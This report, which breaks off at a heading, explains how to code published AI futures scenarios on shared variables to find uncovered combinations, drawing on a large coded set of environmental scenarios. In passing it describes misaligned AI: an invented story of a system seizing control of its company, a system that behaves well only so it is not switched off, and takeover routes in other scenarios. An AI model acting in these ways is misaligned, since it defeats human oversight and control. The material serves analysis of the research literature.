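# Coding published AI scenarios on common variables to find gaps

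## What it means to code scenarios, and what a gap is

A scenario describes a possible path or end state of artificial intelligence (AI) development and its effects on society. Researchers, think tanks, governments and bloggers have published many scenarios, ranging from book-length accounts that give events month by month to single paragraphs in government reports. Coding a scenario means reading it and recording where it stands on a fixed list of questions, such as when advanced AI arrives and who controls it. Social scientists do the same with newspapers and speeches, and call it content analysis. Once coders have done this for every scenario in a collection, or corpus, they can count how often each combination of answers occurs and look for combinations that none of the scenarios describe.

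Two invented stories are enough to show the procedure.

In *Sprint*, a single company automates its own AI research in 2029. Within weeks, its newest system far exceeds human ability in every field. The system has a goal its developers never intended, and it takes control of the company, then of much else. No government has a rule in force that could have stopped the final training run.

*Handover.* During the 2040s, AI systems from dozens of firms reach human level and take over office work, then engineering, then most research. It takes another fifteen years for them to move far beyond human ability. The systems broadly do what people want, and a treaty among the main AI powers limits the largest training runs and provides for inspections.

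Most readers will find *Handover* the more reassuring of the two, but it is hard to say why, because the stories differ on several points at once. A small table shows each difference separately.

| Variable | *Sprint* | *Handover* |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | before 2035 | 2035 or later |
| Takeoff speed | fast | slow |
| Polarity | unipolar | multipolar |
| Alignment outcome | misaligned | aligned |
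| Governance | weak | strong |

Each row of the table is a variable, and the entries in it are values. A scenario's profile is its full list of values. Five variables with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, called cells. *Sprint* occupies one cell and *Handover* another, which leaves 30 empty. Coverage is the share of cells that the corpus occupies, here 2 of 32, or about 6%. An analyst can also measure coverage by pairs of values, such as "fast" together with "unipolar". There are 40 such pairs, and the two stories contain 20 of them, so coverage by pairs is 50%.

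An empty cell is a gap only if the combination is possible and relevant. For example, changing one value in *Sprint* would put the treaty from *Handover* in force when the company automates its research. The inspectors might notice in time, or a few weeks might be too short for any inspection to matter. Neither story covers this case, which is the one a treaty negotiator would most want to read about.

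Published scenarios are rarely this easy to code. *Take-Off* is one of five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In this scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and safety loses out to race dynamics. A coder can easily enter "before 2035", "fast", "misaligned" and "weak", but polarity is harder. The scenario scores low on the spread of AI development and access, which points towards "unipolar", but a race requires at least two competitors, which points towards "multipolar". If the coder enters "unipolar", *Take-Off* falls in the same cell as *Sprint* and the number of occupied cells stays at two. If the coder enters "multipolar", the number rises to three. A codebook, which is a set of written definitions and rules, is meant to settle such choices in advance. It also covers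 variables on which a scenario gives no information.

### The five variables

**Timeline** is the date or period in which a scenario places a stated AI milestone. The milestone matters as much as the date, because two scenarios may both give 2030 but for different milestones. One common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across all cognitive domains. Another is transformative AI (TAI), meaning systems able to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

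**Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes slow takeoff as continuous, observable progress that may still be faster than exponential, and fast takeoff as sudden gains that happen faster than outsiders can observe. By this definition, a "slow" takeoff could be over in a couple of years. Because a scenario can be both quick and continuous, whoever writes the codebook has to choose whether this variable measures duration or continuity.

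**Polarity** is whether one AI system or actor ends up dominant (unipolar) or several do (multipolar). Some writers count only AI systems. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, contrasts a future shaped by a single superintelligence with one shaped by several that cooperate or compete. It suggests that the multipolar future is probably safer because humans are less likely to lose all power in it. Coding polarity and outcome separately lets readers see how often published scenarios link the two in this way.

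**Alignment outcome** is whether the AI systems in the scenario pursue goals that people would endorse. The value "misaligned" covers two failures. In outer misalignment, the developers train the system on an objective that does not capture what they want, and the system pursues that objective. For example, a system trained to reduce reported crime may suppress the reports instead. In inner misalignment, the system learns a goal other than the training objective, even if that objective was sound. For example, it might learn to avoid being switched off, and behave well only while that helps it stay on. The distinction affects which remedy could have worked, even though it may hardly change how a takeover story ends, because a better training objective addresses outer misalignment but may leave inner misalignment untouched.

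**Governance** covers the laws, institutions and agreements that constrain AI development, and whether anybody enforces them. It is the most loosely defined of the five variables, since it includes a company's voluntary promise, a national licensing law and a treaty with inspectors. Coding it only as weak or strong hides most of the differences between these.

### Why a map of scenarios is useful

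Policymakers use scenarios to test plans. UK departments checked policies against the first version of the AI 2030 scenarios, which the Government Office for Science developed in 2023. The office hopes that the 2026 version will serve as a shared baseline across government. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers four scenarios as a baseline for analysing impacts, and *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers five for stress-testing policy. Sharing a set of scenarios saves departments effort and lets them compare results, but it also means that no department tests its plans against a future the set leaves out.

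Such omissions can be deliberate. CFG left out of its scenarios the case in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it judged misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought the case unlikely. Both reasons are sensible, but a ministry that relies on this set alone won't consider how its rules on open models would perform if the models turned out to be mostly harmless.

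The map shows combinations of variables because an analyst who looks at one variable at a time would miss how they interact. In a February 2024 post for the think tank Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke crossed three timelines (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, to get nine scenarios. Judged on timeline alone, a later AGI looks better than an earlier one. But if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier AGI might be preferable because its benefits would arrive sooner. Justin Bullock and colleagues later compared three strategies for governing transformative AI (cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium) and found that preferences among them also shifted with the timeline and the difficulty of alignment.

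Writers on AI futures have long suspected that the literature is too narrow. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warned that narrow assumptions are especially dangerous where the effects may be irreversible, and observed that few explorations of advanced AI had used rigorous methods from futures studies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argued that stories of gradual change leave out how public reactions could feed back into AI development and change its course. It supported this claim of a gap with social mechanisms and historical analogies. A coded corpus would add a count of how many gradual scenarios include such reactions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative. Without a coded corpus, a writer who takes up the offer cannot easily tell which alternatives already exist.

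### The AI Clarity agenda and its results

Convergence Analysis set out in 2024 to do much of this work. Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024), in *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, promised a research programme on AI scenarios and two major technical reports within the year. Convergence Analysis then published the detailed plan, *AI Clarity*, that spring. Its scenario part had four steps: identify pathways to existential hazards, collect and review publicly proposed AI scenarios, select the key parameters on which they vary, and generate additional scenarios from combinations of those parameters. A second part would then evaluate strategies across the results. This report calls those parameters variables.

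The plan has no explicit step for coding the collected scenarios on the chosen parameters and counting which combinations occur. Without that step, a researcher who generates a combination cannot tell whether it is new. The plan also gave priority from the start to catastrophic scenarios with short timelines over other combinations.

Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, counts ten articles and reports from the programme, including a review of timeline forecasts, a study of whether AI systems will act as agents and seek power, and work on "theories of victory" (descriptions of how humanity avoids catastrophe). The organisation also founded the AI Scenarios Network, with more than 30 members. In October 2024 it co-hosted a two-day conference where economists, policy experts and forecasters worked through three scenarios of AI capability by 2030. Convergence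 Analysis' *Threshold 2030* covers the conference.

Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (February 2025) comes closest to the promised new combinations. It describes seven ways transformative AI could arrive by 2035. Five come from a tree that branches on whether growth in computing power for training hits a serious bottleneck, whether investment and other feedback in the wider economy can overcome it, and whether and how strongly AI systems speed up AI research. In *Straight Path*, for instance, more computing power is enough to reach transformative AI. In *New Spark*, that route stalls, and AI systems that do AI research keep progress at its earlier pace. The method is systematic, but it explores only one row of the table above in depth, because all seven scenarios have the same value for timeline and the tree does not branch on polarity, alignment outcome or governance.

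Neither the impact review nor LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)*, a list of the organisation's posts as of April 2025, includes a coded collection of published scenarios, and none seems to have appeared by late 2026. Lack of money may be part of the reason, since funding was due to run out in June 2025, according to the review. Interests had also shifted towards the economics of advanced AI, and Cheng now directs research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing AI's economic benefits. Some of the work continued in other groups. CFG took part in the AI Scenarios Network while building its own set of scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, which allow 512 combinations. Its team also chose the parameters itself, without first coding other people's scenarios.

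### What has been written, what is possible and what is likely

A table of coded scenarios shows which futures people have written about, but it doesn't directly show which are possible or likely.

Authors write scenarios for different purposes. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of scenario-writing about AI in the news, uses a distinction by Börjeson and colleagues between predictive scenarios (what will happen), explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (how to reach a given target). The same profile might be a forecast in one document and a goal in another, so an occupied cell shows only that somebody described the combination, not that they expected it.

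Deciding which combinations are possible means judging which values can go together. For its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other, discarded the implausible and incoherent combinations, and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote those up. The other eight were judged coherent but never written up. The five scenarios cover 16% of the cells if all 32 combinations count, and 38% if only the 13 do. The second figure is more useful to someone looking for gaps, but it depends on the team's judgement, and CFG, which made similar cuts, concedes that views of plausibility vary from person to person.

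Coding scenarios reveals even less about their likelihood, which the Government Office for Science declined to estimate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) shows how little can be inferred from a count of scenarios. It lists 2 scenarios with transformative AGI and 20 without, which might suggest a neutral starting guess of 2 in 22, or 9%. If the numbers were reversed, the same reasoning would give 91%. The paper still argues that the odds are probably low, because far more paths fail to reach transformative AGI than reach it. Convergence Analysis, by contrast, argues that having several plausible routes to transformative AI by 2035 should strengthen belief in short timelines.

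The Convergence argument has some merit. If AI systems doing AI research could sustain progress after growth in computing power stalls, two routes make the outcome more likely than one would. But the strength of the argument depends on how probable each route is and whether a single obstacle would block them all. Listing seven routes adds nothing by itself, since an author can split one route into three without making anything more likely. Adding detail doesn't help either. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports, sceptics of long, specific scenarios point out that a chain of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole.

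An author's forecast can also come to differ from the published scenario. According to the same review, the *AI 2027* team has moved its median estimates later, towards 2030. A coder still enters the date given in the scenario.

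## A completed example: 993 environmental scenarios placed on three axes

Environmental research has a collection of scenarios coded on common variables, which AI research still seems to lack. *Between continuous presents and disruptive futures* (Lauer, de Castro and Carpintero, 2024) collects global environmental scenarios from the scientific literature and codes each for its assumptions about the economy, government and nature. The aim was to find out how many of these scenarios keep today's institutions unchanged.

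### From search results to scores

The team ran two keyword searches on Google Scholar for works in English published between January 2000 and January 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 2,813 titles. They kept a work if it used or developed a scenario that covered the whole world, ran to at least 2050 and had a written storyline. They found seven more by following references and citations from these works. The final set had 243 works containing 993 scenarios, but many of these were repeats, because climate modellers often take an existing storyline as their input. After merging repeats and slight adaptations, the team had 342 distinct scenarios.

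The coding scheme has three axes, each running from today's dominant arrangement to its opposite. The first runs from capitalism to post-capitalism, and the second from government by states to governance beyond the state. The third runs from an anthropocentric view, in which humans are separate from nature and above it, to an ecocentric view, in which humans are part of nature and nature has value of its own.

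Since "capitalist" is too broad to apply consistently, the team split the axes into 48 indicators, arranged in opposed pairs (11 for the economy, 8 for governance and 5 for nature). One economic pair contrasts allocation by markets with allocation by other means. A scenario in which global markets become more integrated gets +1, one in which barter replaces market prices gets −1, and one with elements of both gets 0. Adding up the pair scores on each axis gives a total between −11 and +11 for the economy, −8 and +8 for governance, and −5 and +5 for nature.

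Lauer coded all the scenarios from a codebook, left the difficult cases until the end and discussed them with the other two authors. The team revised the codes after the first half and again after the first full pass. A single coder helps keep the standard consistent across more than 8,000 judgements (342 scenarios with 24 pairs each). But the article reports no independent second coding, so readers cannot tell how often another coder would have disagreed.

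Most scenarios don't cover many of the pairs. For each missing pair, the team entered a default value that describes the world today. A scenario that covers none of the pairs therefore scores +11 for the economy, +5 for governance and +3 for nature, the same scores the team gives the present.

### Where the scenarios fell

Cutting each axis at zero produces eight octants. Lauer and colleagues count 294 scenarios that depart from the present on no axis, 37 that depart on one, 5 on two and 5 on three. Their descriptions of individual scenarios allow these totals to be split by octant.

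| Economy | Governance | View of nature | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitalist | states | anthropocentric | 294 |
| capitalist | beyond states | anthropocentric | 20 |
| post-capitalist | states | anthropocentric | 13 |
| capitalist | states | ecocentric | 4 |
| capitalist | beyond states | ecocentric | 3 |
| post-capitalist | beyond states | anthropocentric | 2 |
| post-capitalist | states | ecocentric | 0 |
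| post-capitalist | beyond states | ecocentric | 5 |

These add up to 341. The remaining scenario did not fit the scheme, and the team placed it at zero on all three axes.

A single octant holds 86% of the scenarios, whereas an even spread would put one eighth of them, about 43, in each. Reporting only coverage would hide this concentration and make the literature look varied, because seven of the eight octants (88%) are occupied. Coverage also depends on the size of the cells. If every combination of scores counts as its own cell, there are 23 × 17 × 11 = 4,301 cells. Because 83 scenarios share the default point, the corpus can occupy at most 260 of these, or 6%.

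The crowded octant is quite mixed. It holds business-as-usual baselines and 16 scenarios that are even more state-centred than the present, such as *Climate Wars* and *Fractured World*. Three scenarios near its inner edge have shorter working hours, public provision of goods and strong redistribution between countries, and their economies either shrink or no longer aim at growth. They count as capitalist, like the rest of the octant, because they score +1 or +2 on the economy axis.

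The empty octant would hold scenarios in which states still govern, the economy serves needs instead of profit, and people treat nature as valuable in itself. That combination isn't obviously incoherent. Under the default rule, a scenario that broke with capitalism and anthropocentrism without mentioning states would also have been placed there. But the five scenarios that break with both also describe new forms of governance, from self-sufficient communities to global confederations.

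Lauer and colleagues conclude from the correlation between the axes that today's economy, governance and view of nature form a block, and that a scenario that challenges one will sooner or later break with the others. Their own counts give this limited support, since 37 of the 47 scenarios that depart from the present do so on only one axis. The same three researchers have since published six scenarios of fast transitions to sustainability in *Beyond Green capitalism*, starting from the state's role in social change.

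### Counting scenarios and counting uses

The literature looks even narrower when every use of a scenario is counted. Nine scenarios account for 588 of the 993 uses. Five are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), and the other four (A1, A2, B1 and B2) come from an older family that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in 2000. All nine lie in the same octant as the present. The most used scenarios outside that octant, *Policy Reform* and *Great Transition*, appear five times each.

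Researchers created both families as common baselines for climate studies, so heavy reuse is to be expected. The 588 uses are good evidence of which futures shape climate research but a poor measure of how many futures people have imagined, so the 342 distinct scenarios are a better base for finding gaps.

Lauer and colleagues also suspect that scientists prefer pleasant futures, because the SSPs about regional rivalry (86 uses) and inequality (73) are used less often than the one about sustainability (116). This evidence is weak, because the scenario of fossil-fuelled growth has 90 uses, only four more than regional rivalry.

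Modelling also seems to narrow the range. Researchers had run computer simulations of about 65% of the scenarios, and these scored closer to the present than the purely verbal ones. On governance, for example, the modelled scenarios averaged 4.4 and the verbal ones 2.4. A collection of only modelled scenarios would have missed some of the more unusual futures.

*Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024), however, assessed six individual global sets and found that they did relatively well on diversity. The two results are compatible, because a team can deliberately space out the few scenarios in its own set, whereas nobody coordinates a whole literature.

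### How much of the result comes from silence

The default rule's influence is clearest in the 83 scenarios on the default point. Lauer and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios in that area tend to be there because they describe no change, not because they affirm the present. Across the corpus, defaults determine about 72% of the scenarios' final positions. Only 51 of the 342 scenarios contain any information about who owns property, and only 53 indicate whether the economy aims at profit or at meeting needs, while 241 mention economic growth or its reversal.

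The researchers defend the rule by arguing that if a scenario describes no change in some part of society, it implies that this part will stay the same. They accept that the rule may overstate continuity, since a critical author may not spell out every point. But they are looking for systematic breaks with the present, which do not depend on one or two indicators. They also observed that scenarios that departed from the present on one indicator tended to do so on others, because their authors were generally more alert to social change.

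The scoring weakens this defence. On the economic axis, a silent scenario starts at +11, and each pair it reverses takes off two points. A story that explicitly ends growth, profit-seeking, private ownership, wage labour and market allocation, but doesn't mention the other six pairs, still scores +1 and counts as capitalist. A scenario has to depart from the default on at least six pairs to cross the line on the economy, but on only three for governance and two for nature. Short texts are therefore unlikely to count as post-capitalist, however radical they are. But these thresholds cannot explain the whole pattern, because the fewest scenarios cross the line on nature, which has the lowest threshold.

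The paper also reports that its main findings held when the scoring no longer assumed that all indicators weigh the same. This test is useful, but it does little to check the default rule. All eleven economic defaults are capitalist, so a scenario that doesn't mention the economy scores as fully capitalist under any set of weights.

This matters more for some claims than for others. The claim that few scenarios describe an alternative to today's institutions is well supported, because a text that never mentions property does not describe a different system of property, even if its author had one in mind. The claim that most scenarios assume capitalism will continue relies much more on the default. The rule would be harder to apply to AI scenarios because, although a coder could carry forward today's form of governance when a scenario doesn't mention it, takeoff speed has no present-day value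 to use.

### Sorting scenarios into ready-made types

A quicker method is to take an existing list of scenario types, often called archetypes, and assign each scenario to the type it most resembles. Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues did this in *Scenario Archetypes* (2012) to find out whether a British urban regeneration project could reuse an existing set of scenarios instead of writing another. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted over 160 of them into six types from the Global Scenario Group, an international team that first proposed its scenarios in 1997.

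The six types come in three pairs. In the "conventional worlds", either markets lead (*Market Forces*) or governments push hard for sustainability (*Policy Reform*). The "great transitions" bring new values, either on a global scale (*New Sustainability Paradigm*) or in self-reliant local communities (*Eco-Communalism*). In "barbarization", either elites retreat behind walls (*Fortress World*) or order collapses altogether (*Breakdown*).

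Hunt and colleagues started from matches that earlier authors had proposed and added scenarios with similar descriptions and core values. They concluded that visions of the future that seem different converge on the six types. However, they had no category for scenarios that matched none of the types, and they do not explain what happened to the nearly 290 they left unsorted. They also listed some scenarios under two types, which makes a match easier to find. Lauer and colleagues also found heavy concentration, but they could have found a different result because their scheme allowed scenarios to land far from the present.

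The types can also hide large differences. Hunt and colleagues list the IPCC's A2 scenario under both *Fortress World* and *Breakdown*. In Lauer's coding, A2 is more state-centred than the present (+7), while *Fortress World* and *Breakdown* both fall on the opposite side of the axis, beyond the state.

The two studies also differ on governance in *Policy Reform*. Lauer codes it −3, which places it beyond the state, but Hunt and colleagues quote a 2010 description, co-written by Paul Raskin of the Global Scenario Group, in which it leaves the state-centred international order largely intact. The scenario may have changed since the 2002 text Lauer used, or a second coder might have read that text differently.

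Ready-made types can still reveal imbalances. Only three scenarios matched *Breakdown*, which Hunt and colleagues suggest may be because it is the world people would least like to consider possible. But such types cannot easily reveal a kind of future that is missing from the list. Three earlier classifications that Hunt and colleagues reviewed had a separate type for worlds transformed by technology. One of them, by Morita and colleagues, put 21 of its 124 scenarios in this group, including stories in which technology solves most of humanity's problems. The tables that match older types to the six have a dash instead of a match for high-tech futures.

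Hunt and colleagues argue that a technology type is "perhaps not required", because technology plays a part in all the other types and what matters is the force that drives people to adopt it. This is reasonable for their purpose, since a city planner may care more about whether regulation or changed habits lead households to save water than about which device they use. But the argument would not hold if technology itself became the main cause of change, a possibility that many AI scenarios explore. Hunt and colleagues also state that almost 280 scenarios match if one goes back to 1980, but it is hard to reach that figure without counting the 21 high-tech scenarios that their table leaves unmatched.

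### The scenario that did not fit

Only one scenario in Lauer's corpus, *Inversion*, does not fit on the three axes. It comes from film and describes a future in which a superior civilisation or organism outpaces or controls humanity, so that humans no longer dominate the planet. The axes record whether states or other human institutions govern, and whether humans regard themselves as above nature, but not whether humans are still in charge. *Sprint*, the invented story of an AI takeover, would have failed to fit for the same reason.

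The team therefore placed *Inversion* at zero on every axis and described it as an outlier. The description is essential because a scenario that mixes old and new institutions equally also scores zero. The team's rule also counts zero as a departure from the present, so its totals of 21 post-capitalist, 31 post-state and 13 post-anthropocentric scenarios each include *Inversion*, even though it isn't about any of these changes.

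Lauer's corpus could include *Inversion* only because other researchers had derived their types from the films they studied. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, observed that futurists routinely rely on four types proposed by Jim Dator (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation), although nobody had rigorously tested them. They analysed 140 science fiction films without fixing the categories in advance and arrived at six types, including *Inversion*. Lauer's corpus counts each of these types as a single scenario, even though each summarises a group of films.

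Building categories from the material has its own drawbacks. Lee, in *Beyond archetypes* (2021), objects that Fergnani and Song put *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* in one type, a label too broad to account for what makes each film distinctive. A list of such types also can't contain an empty cell, because each type is built from at least one existing story. To find gaps, an analyst needs categories defined independently of the corpus, as Lauer's octants are.

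Fixed categories can therefore reveal a missing type only if a scenario doesn't fit them and the coder records this. Every variable could include a value such as "none of these" for this purpose, but someone would then have to read the scenarios given that value and consider whether they share a feature the scheme lacks.

Even then, the coding will miss some gaps. In *Toward global environmental scenarios for (and by) the 'bottom billion'?*, Lauer, Llases and López Muñoz (2025) argue that existing scenarios lack paths to liberation for the world's poorest people. The gap they identified through decolonial thought does not correspond to any octant. The 2024 scheme does have a pair of indicators for inequality between regions, but it is one of eleven pairs in the economic score, so a scenario can improve on it without moving to another octant.

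## Collecting the scenarios to be coded

A cell can be empty because nobody has written such a scenario, or because the people collecting scenarios missed it. Anyone who reports a gap therefore has to describe their search in enough detail for others to repeat it. Lauer and colleagues could start from Google Scholar, but AGI forecasts appear mostly on blogs, in online forums and on prediction markets, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the US research organisation RAND. RAND's team relied on its knowledge of the field and did not attempt a systematic review, which is reasonable for an overview but not enough to show that a scenario is missing.

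### Stating the population and the rules

The team first states its population, which is the full set of scenarios it wants to draw conclusions about. The population might be "all scenarios published between January 2020 and November 2026, in English, Chinese or Spanish, in which AI changes society as a whole". The team needs to give an end date because new scenarios keep appearing, and to name the languages because scenarios in Chinese may fill a gap found among those in English.

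Inclusion rules turn this statement into tests that two people can apply to the same document. Four would cover most cases:

- The text describes a path or an end state, and not only a date or a probability.
- AI is a main cause of the changes.
- The changes affect a whole country or the world, and not just one profession or product.
- The text is public, and the team can save a copy.

Requiring a minimum level of detail, such as information on at least three of the five variables, would save work but exclude short texts and some careful ones. For example, the three projections in the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for 2026 to 2029, differ only in the speed of technical progress. The institute treats policy and public reactions as consequences of that speed. Such a text may contain little on polarity or alignment, but it still belongs in a corpus about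 timelines and takeoff. Coders can mark the variables it doesn't address as "silent".

### Which kinds of writing to include

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the kinds of work that explore AI futures. Most of its examples date from 2018 or earlier, but it is still a good checklist. The table groups these kinds of work and lists a suggested treatment for each.

| Kind of work | What it offers a coder | Suggested treatment |
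|---|---|---|
| Novels, films and other fiction | whole worlds, often extreme ones | code a sample as a separate group |
| Books and essays from one discipline | arguments, sometimes with a path | include passages that follow a path |
| Expert surveys and public polls | dates and opinions | exclude |
| Studies by mixed groups of experts | often several contrasting futures | include |
| Evidence reviews | findings from many works | exclude, but follow the references |
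| Extrapolated trends | curves for computing power or performance | exclude unless the author describes the effects on society |
| Workshops and role-plays | storylines that participants develop | include published write-ups |
| Video games | rules that generate many storylines | exclude |

Strategy games are one reason to define carefully what counts as a scenario. In some of them, AI is one of many technologies, and a player can combine it with almost any kind of diplomacy or economy. If every possible playthrough counted as a scenario, one game could fill most of the cells with futures that no one has described.

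The decision to include fiction has the largest effect on the size of the corpus. Avin calls fiction overly abundant and points out that some works use fantastical technology mainly to explore another subject, such as emotion or power. A team could include only stories in which AI's effect on society is a main subject. Leaving fiction out would be simpler, but the one scenario that did not fit Lauer's axes, *Inversion*, came from film. Reporting coverage with and without fiction lets readers see how much the coverage depends on it.

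A forecast with a single storyline, such as *AI 2027*, passes the first test because it describes events. A survey result does not, even if it gives a precise date. General arguments are harder to place. RAND's review groups experts into camps. One camp, the "scaling maximalists", expects existing methods and more computing power to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. A coder could fill in much of a profile from this description, but RAND's team assembled the camp from the views of several people. Counting the camp as a scenario would make a cell appear occupied although nobody had told that story.

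Company essays often mix argument with prediction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a loop in which AI systems that are good at coding and research help to produce the next generation of systems. The passage qualifies because it describes a path, though a short one. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to record his affiliation, not to exclude the text. RAND's review warns that the firms investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about timing, so their forecasts and spending can reinforce each other. The think tank CFG kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to protect its independence. A corpus, however, is meant to record what people have published, and company stories may be among the most widely read.

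Scenario sets published by governments are easy to find and usually include an explanation of their methods, but they can leave things out by design. The Government Office for Science assumed no intervention by the UK government in any of its five scenarios, so that departments could test policies against them. A coder who enters "weak" governance for one of these scenarios, *Take-Off*, is therefore partly recording that assumption.

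Takeover stories often describe only how an AI seizes control or only the outcome, which may be set long afterwards. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an undated web page, maps 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist and separately lists eight routes to an AI takeover. Routes and outcomes both qualify for coding, though each will leave many variables unspecified. The team should not join one author's route to another's outcome, because that would create a new scenario.

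### Searching and screening

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews how computing researchers use scenarios about emerging technologies, and documents its screening well enough to serve as a model. The team searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 with any of twelve phrases in the title or abstract. They added four papers by hand from a recent conference, bringing the total to 555 records.

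Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts in rounds of 50 until their agreement on what to include reached a kappa of 0.94, where kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. One of them then screened the remaining 355 records alone. Screening removed 436 records, and reading the other 119 in full removed 60 more, which left 59 papers.

Barnett and colleagues also counted their reasons for excluding records. Of the 436 records, 183 were not about imagined futures (some used "scenario-based" for tests of self-driving cars), 167 were not full research articles and 76 did not concern an emerging technology. These counts let a reader see what a different rule would have changed. For AI scenarios, admitting only full research articles would remove much of the material, including *AI 2027*. Barnett and colleagues also excluded entirely fictional technologies, such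 as devices that manipulate time. Applied strictly to AI, that rule could exclude any story about superintelligence.

The kappa of 0.94 measures agreement only on the abstracts. Barnett and colleagues report no agreement figure for the full-text stage, where the decisions were probably harder and half of the papers were excluded. They also used only one main database, considered only papers in English and did not consult websites that accompanied the papers. The last restriction would matter here because a scenario can itself be a website, as *AI 2027* is.

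The review is a model for collecting documents, but its coding cannot show which AI futures are missing. It recorded the technology, what each paper called its method, the scenarios' content, medium and purpose, who wrote and evaluated them, and how much say participants had. It had no variable for timeline, takeoff speed, polarity or alignment outcome. It also counted papers rather than individual scenarios, and only 21 of the 59 papers were mainly about AI.

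A keyword search can miss relevant scenarios because writers use different terms for them. Only two of the 59 papers mainly used the term "scenario building", whereas 33 used "speculative design". Terms also vary in writing on advanced AI, where the OECD describes "trajectories", the appliedAI Institute "projections" and CFG "possible futures". A team can rely less on keywords by following references, searching the main forums and asking scenario writers what they have read.

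Existing lists can help the team find more scenarios, but their compilers used their own rules for what to include. The compiler of *60+ Possible Futures*, an online brainstorm, offered to add any scenario that did not substantially overlap with the others and that the compiler thought had at least a 0.01% chance of happening. An entry may also be a single line with no published scenario behind it, so the team still has to find the original text or decide whether the line itself qualifies.

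### Splitting documents into scenarios

One document can contain several scenarios, and its headings don't always show how many. *AI 2027* has two branches, one ending in an AI takeover and the other in a utopia of sorts, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement post, *Our first project*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The OECD follows each of its four scenarios with a section of potential variations. The appliedAI Institute presents three projections and also a vision of what could happen in each area of life "if done right", which isn't tied to any of the three.

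| Document | Main scenarios | Including endings, variations and visions |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 1 | 2 |
| CFG | 5 | 10 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| OECD | 4 | at least 8 |
| appliedAI Institute | 3 | at least 4 |
| Total | 18 | at least 29 |

The choice affects the codes as well as the totals. CFG's *Diplomacy*, for example, ends either in *Licensed Utopia*, where AI research advances steadily and under control, or in *Unstable Pause*, where competition starts to drive development again. A coder who treats *Diplomacy* as one scenario has to code only one ending or mix the two.

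The team can split a document into one scenario for each storyline with its own ending. It can't require the storylines to be mutually exclusive, because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five of its scenarios. A variation that changes only one detail can stay with its parent scenario, with a note. The team should split documents before coding them, because otherwise it might separate two endings only when they fell in different cells, which would raise coverage.

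Splitting also creates units that overlap. Some of CFG's scenarios share an opening and then diverge after an event. Two endings that share an opening usually share a timeline, so they provide only one piece of evidence about when their authors expect AI to advance. Each unit therefore needs a label identifying its parent document.

### Merging duplicates and recording versions

Most duplicates in Lauer's corpus were storylines that modellers had reused. Among AI scenarios, the more common problem is probably one text published in several formats. CFG published its scenarios in a full study, on web pages and in a separate document containing only the narratives. The UK set is called *AI Scenarios 2030* on its web page and *AI 2030 Scenarios* in the PDF, so a program that matches exact titles would count it twice. The review by Barnett and colleagues also exists in two versions, a preprint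 and a conference paper, with slightly different wording.

The team merges two texts if they tell the same story, even under different titles, and keeps a list of the duplicates. A text that only borrows a number or an idea from another is not a duplicate. For instance, CFG used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper bound for most of its own estimates but told different stories.

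When scenarios have been revised, the choice of which version to code depends on the purpose of the study. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. It kept the method but made the effect of AI on jobs a separate uncertainty and rewrote the evidence. Anyone studying how official views have changed needs both sets, but a map of what policymakers use now needs only the latest. The appliedAI Institute updates its outlook continuously. In August 2026 it gave its three projections probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%, but these figures may change, so the team should save a dated copy of every web page it codes.

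For each scenario, the team also records the author, institution, country, language, purpose, revisions, and dates of writing and publication. The two dates can be far apart. A scenario for 2030 was set seven years ahead when the UK team wrote it in 2023, but only five years ahead when it was published. Published dates can also conflict. The foreword to the 2026 set gives April 2025 as the date of the earlier publication, while the PDF's contents list refers to "the April 2024 report".

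One newer field records how the text was written. Language models drafted most of the prose in RAND's review, with people directing, checking and revising it. If several teams draft scenarios with the same few models, their stories may resemble one another for that reason alone.

### Which scenarios reach the corpus

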